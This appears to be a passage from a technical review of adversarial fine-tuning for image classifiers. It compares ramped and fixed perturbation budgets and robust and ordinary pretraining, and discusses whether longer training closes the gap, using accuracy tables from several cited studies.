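Equal weighting makes no sense if an attacker can use the full 4/255, because the attacker gains nothing by stopping at 1/255. A's 40% is then the relevant figure. Equal weighting also fits poorly when most inputs are clean and the rest are attacked at full strength, because only the two ends of the curve matter. In that case, B makes fewer errors overall as long as attackers perturb less than two-thirds of the inputs, since its accuracy is 20 points higher on clean inputs and 10 points lower under attack. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an error on a clean input, the threshold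 drops to one-sixth.

If mistakes on clean and perturbed images count equally, the same calculation favors the ramped Swin network on Dogs unless attackers perturb more than about 81% of the images. That makes it an easy choice for a photo app. The choice is harder for a filter meant to stop attackers, because a small loss of accuracy at the full budget could be worse than many mistakes on harmless images.

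### Starting from a robust network

A robustly pretrained network makes the ramp much less necessary. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and robust pretraining for ViT and Swin, and robust pretraining gave better robustness in every setting tested. It mattered most when fine-tuning changed only a few parameters. Adversarially training only the final layer of an ordinary pretrained network gave less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech. *TWINS* (2023) also reports a considerable drop when adversarial fine-tuning starts from a non-robust ResNet-50.

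Ngnawé and colleagues ran both budget schedules on robust networks as well. These are their results for ConvNeXt at 4/255, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

| Pretraining | Budget in fine-tuning | Aircraft | Caltech | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 83.3% / 61.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% |
| Ordinary | Ramp | 78.4% / 38.0% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 88.9% / 57.7% |
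| Robust | Fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 85.2% / 67.1% | 86.1% / 68.4% |
| Robust | Ramp | 80.2% / 49.7% | 87.9% / 66.9% | 88.4% / 63.9% |

With the ramp, the ordinary ConvNeXt matched or exceeded the clean accuracy of the robustly pretrained one fine-tuned at a fixed budget, but it was less robust by 24 points on Aircraft and 11 on Cars. The ordinary model had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the comparison, if anything, understates the value of robust pretraining.

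The ramp reduced the robust ConvNeXt's robustness. On Aircraft, it raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered robust accuracy by 12.3 points. The 12 clean epochs at the start of the ramp probably erase much of what robust pretraining provided. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of a robust Swin network on clean Caltech images, it kept only about 1% of the robustness that adversarial fine-tuning would have given it. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), which tested 231 models, argues that networks gain accuracy on a new task by learning non-robust features.

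Hua and colleagues' own remedy, robust linear initialization, protects those features instead. It first freezes the robust network and trains only the new final layer on perturbed images, then fine-tunes the whole network adversarially. Compared with starting from a random final layer, this raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4 points, averaged over five datasets. Like the ramp, it gives the network an easier start on the new task, but it uses the full budget.

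If the pretrained model is already robust, even one-step attacks can work at a fixed budget. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a robust Swin network with plain FGSM and saw no catastrophic overfitting at 4/255 or 8/255. Averaged over several datasets, robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower than with PGD at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and training took about a quarter of the time. At 24/255, fine-tuning all the parameters failed with both attacks, while training only the final layer remained stable up to 32/255. The figures for individual budgets come from each run's most robust epoch, so they don't include any later decline.

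Hua and colleagues concluded that an ordinary CLIP network could not replace a robust one, despite its much larger training set, but they used a fixed budget. With the ramp, Ngnawé and colleagues' CLIP ConvNeXt reached 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy on Cars, both higher than the robust ConvNeXt's results in the table. The robust ConvNeXt still had higher robust accuracy on Aircraft and Caltech. Large-scale ordinary pretraining can therefore be a good start for some tasks, but this does not show up when the fine-tuning budget is fixed.

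In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues also report that existing adversarial fine-tuning methods for image encoders are often unstable in the early stages, which leads to poor convergence and lower clean accuracy. To address this, they propose using Lagrangian optimisation, which minimises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Their finding is independent evidence of the problem Ngnawé and colleagues describe, but not evidence for their schedule.

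### Would longer fixed-budget training do as well?

If a late start does most of the harm, training for more epochs might fix it without a ramp. Swin on Cars made little progress for its first 20 epochs at 4/255, yet reached 60.2% clean accuracy by epoch 50. In a 200-epoch run with the learning-rate schedule stretched to match, the same delay would take a tenth of the training instead of two-fifths. The Aircraft network, which had only just started to learn, might gain even more.

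Ngnawé and colleagues trained for at most 50 epochs, so they can't rule this out. They argue that the ramp leads to a different solution. For Swin on Cars, at around epoch 37, the ramped network had a much lower clean loss than the fixed-budget network and a similar loss on perturbed images. But the two networks were at different stages of learning the task, so comparing them at one epoch doesn't show where a longer fixed-budget run would end.

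Unequal training progress can look like a difference between methods. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports a robustness gap between fine-tuning and distillation (training one network to imitate another) that shrank when both methods completed their full schedules, from 5.8 points to 0.4 in one run and from 1.8 to 1.1 in another. That comparison didn't involve budget schedules, so it is only an analogy.

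Longer training seems less likely to help where learning was delayed only briefly. On Caltech, learning began by about epoch 10, and the ramp's only remaining advantage is higher clean accuracy. More epochs at the full budget might narrow that gap, but they could also cause robust overfitting, which was negligible over 50 epochs. At 8/255, several fixed-budget runs were still close to chance after 50 epochs, which is too short a run to show whether they would eventually have learned.

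A proper test would run both schedules for 50, 100 and 200 epochs and tune the learning rate separately for each. Even if fixed-budget training caught up with more epochs, the ramp would need less compute. With seven attack steps and one update per image, fixed-budget training takes 400 forward-backward passes per image over 50 epochs and 1,600 over 200. The 50-epoch ramp takes 316 because its first 12 epochs need no attack.
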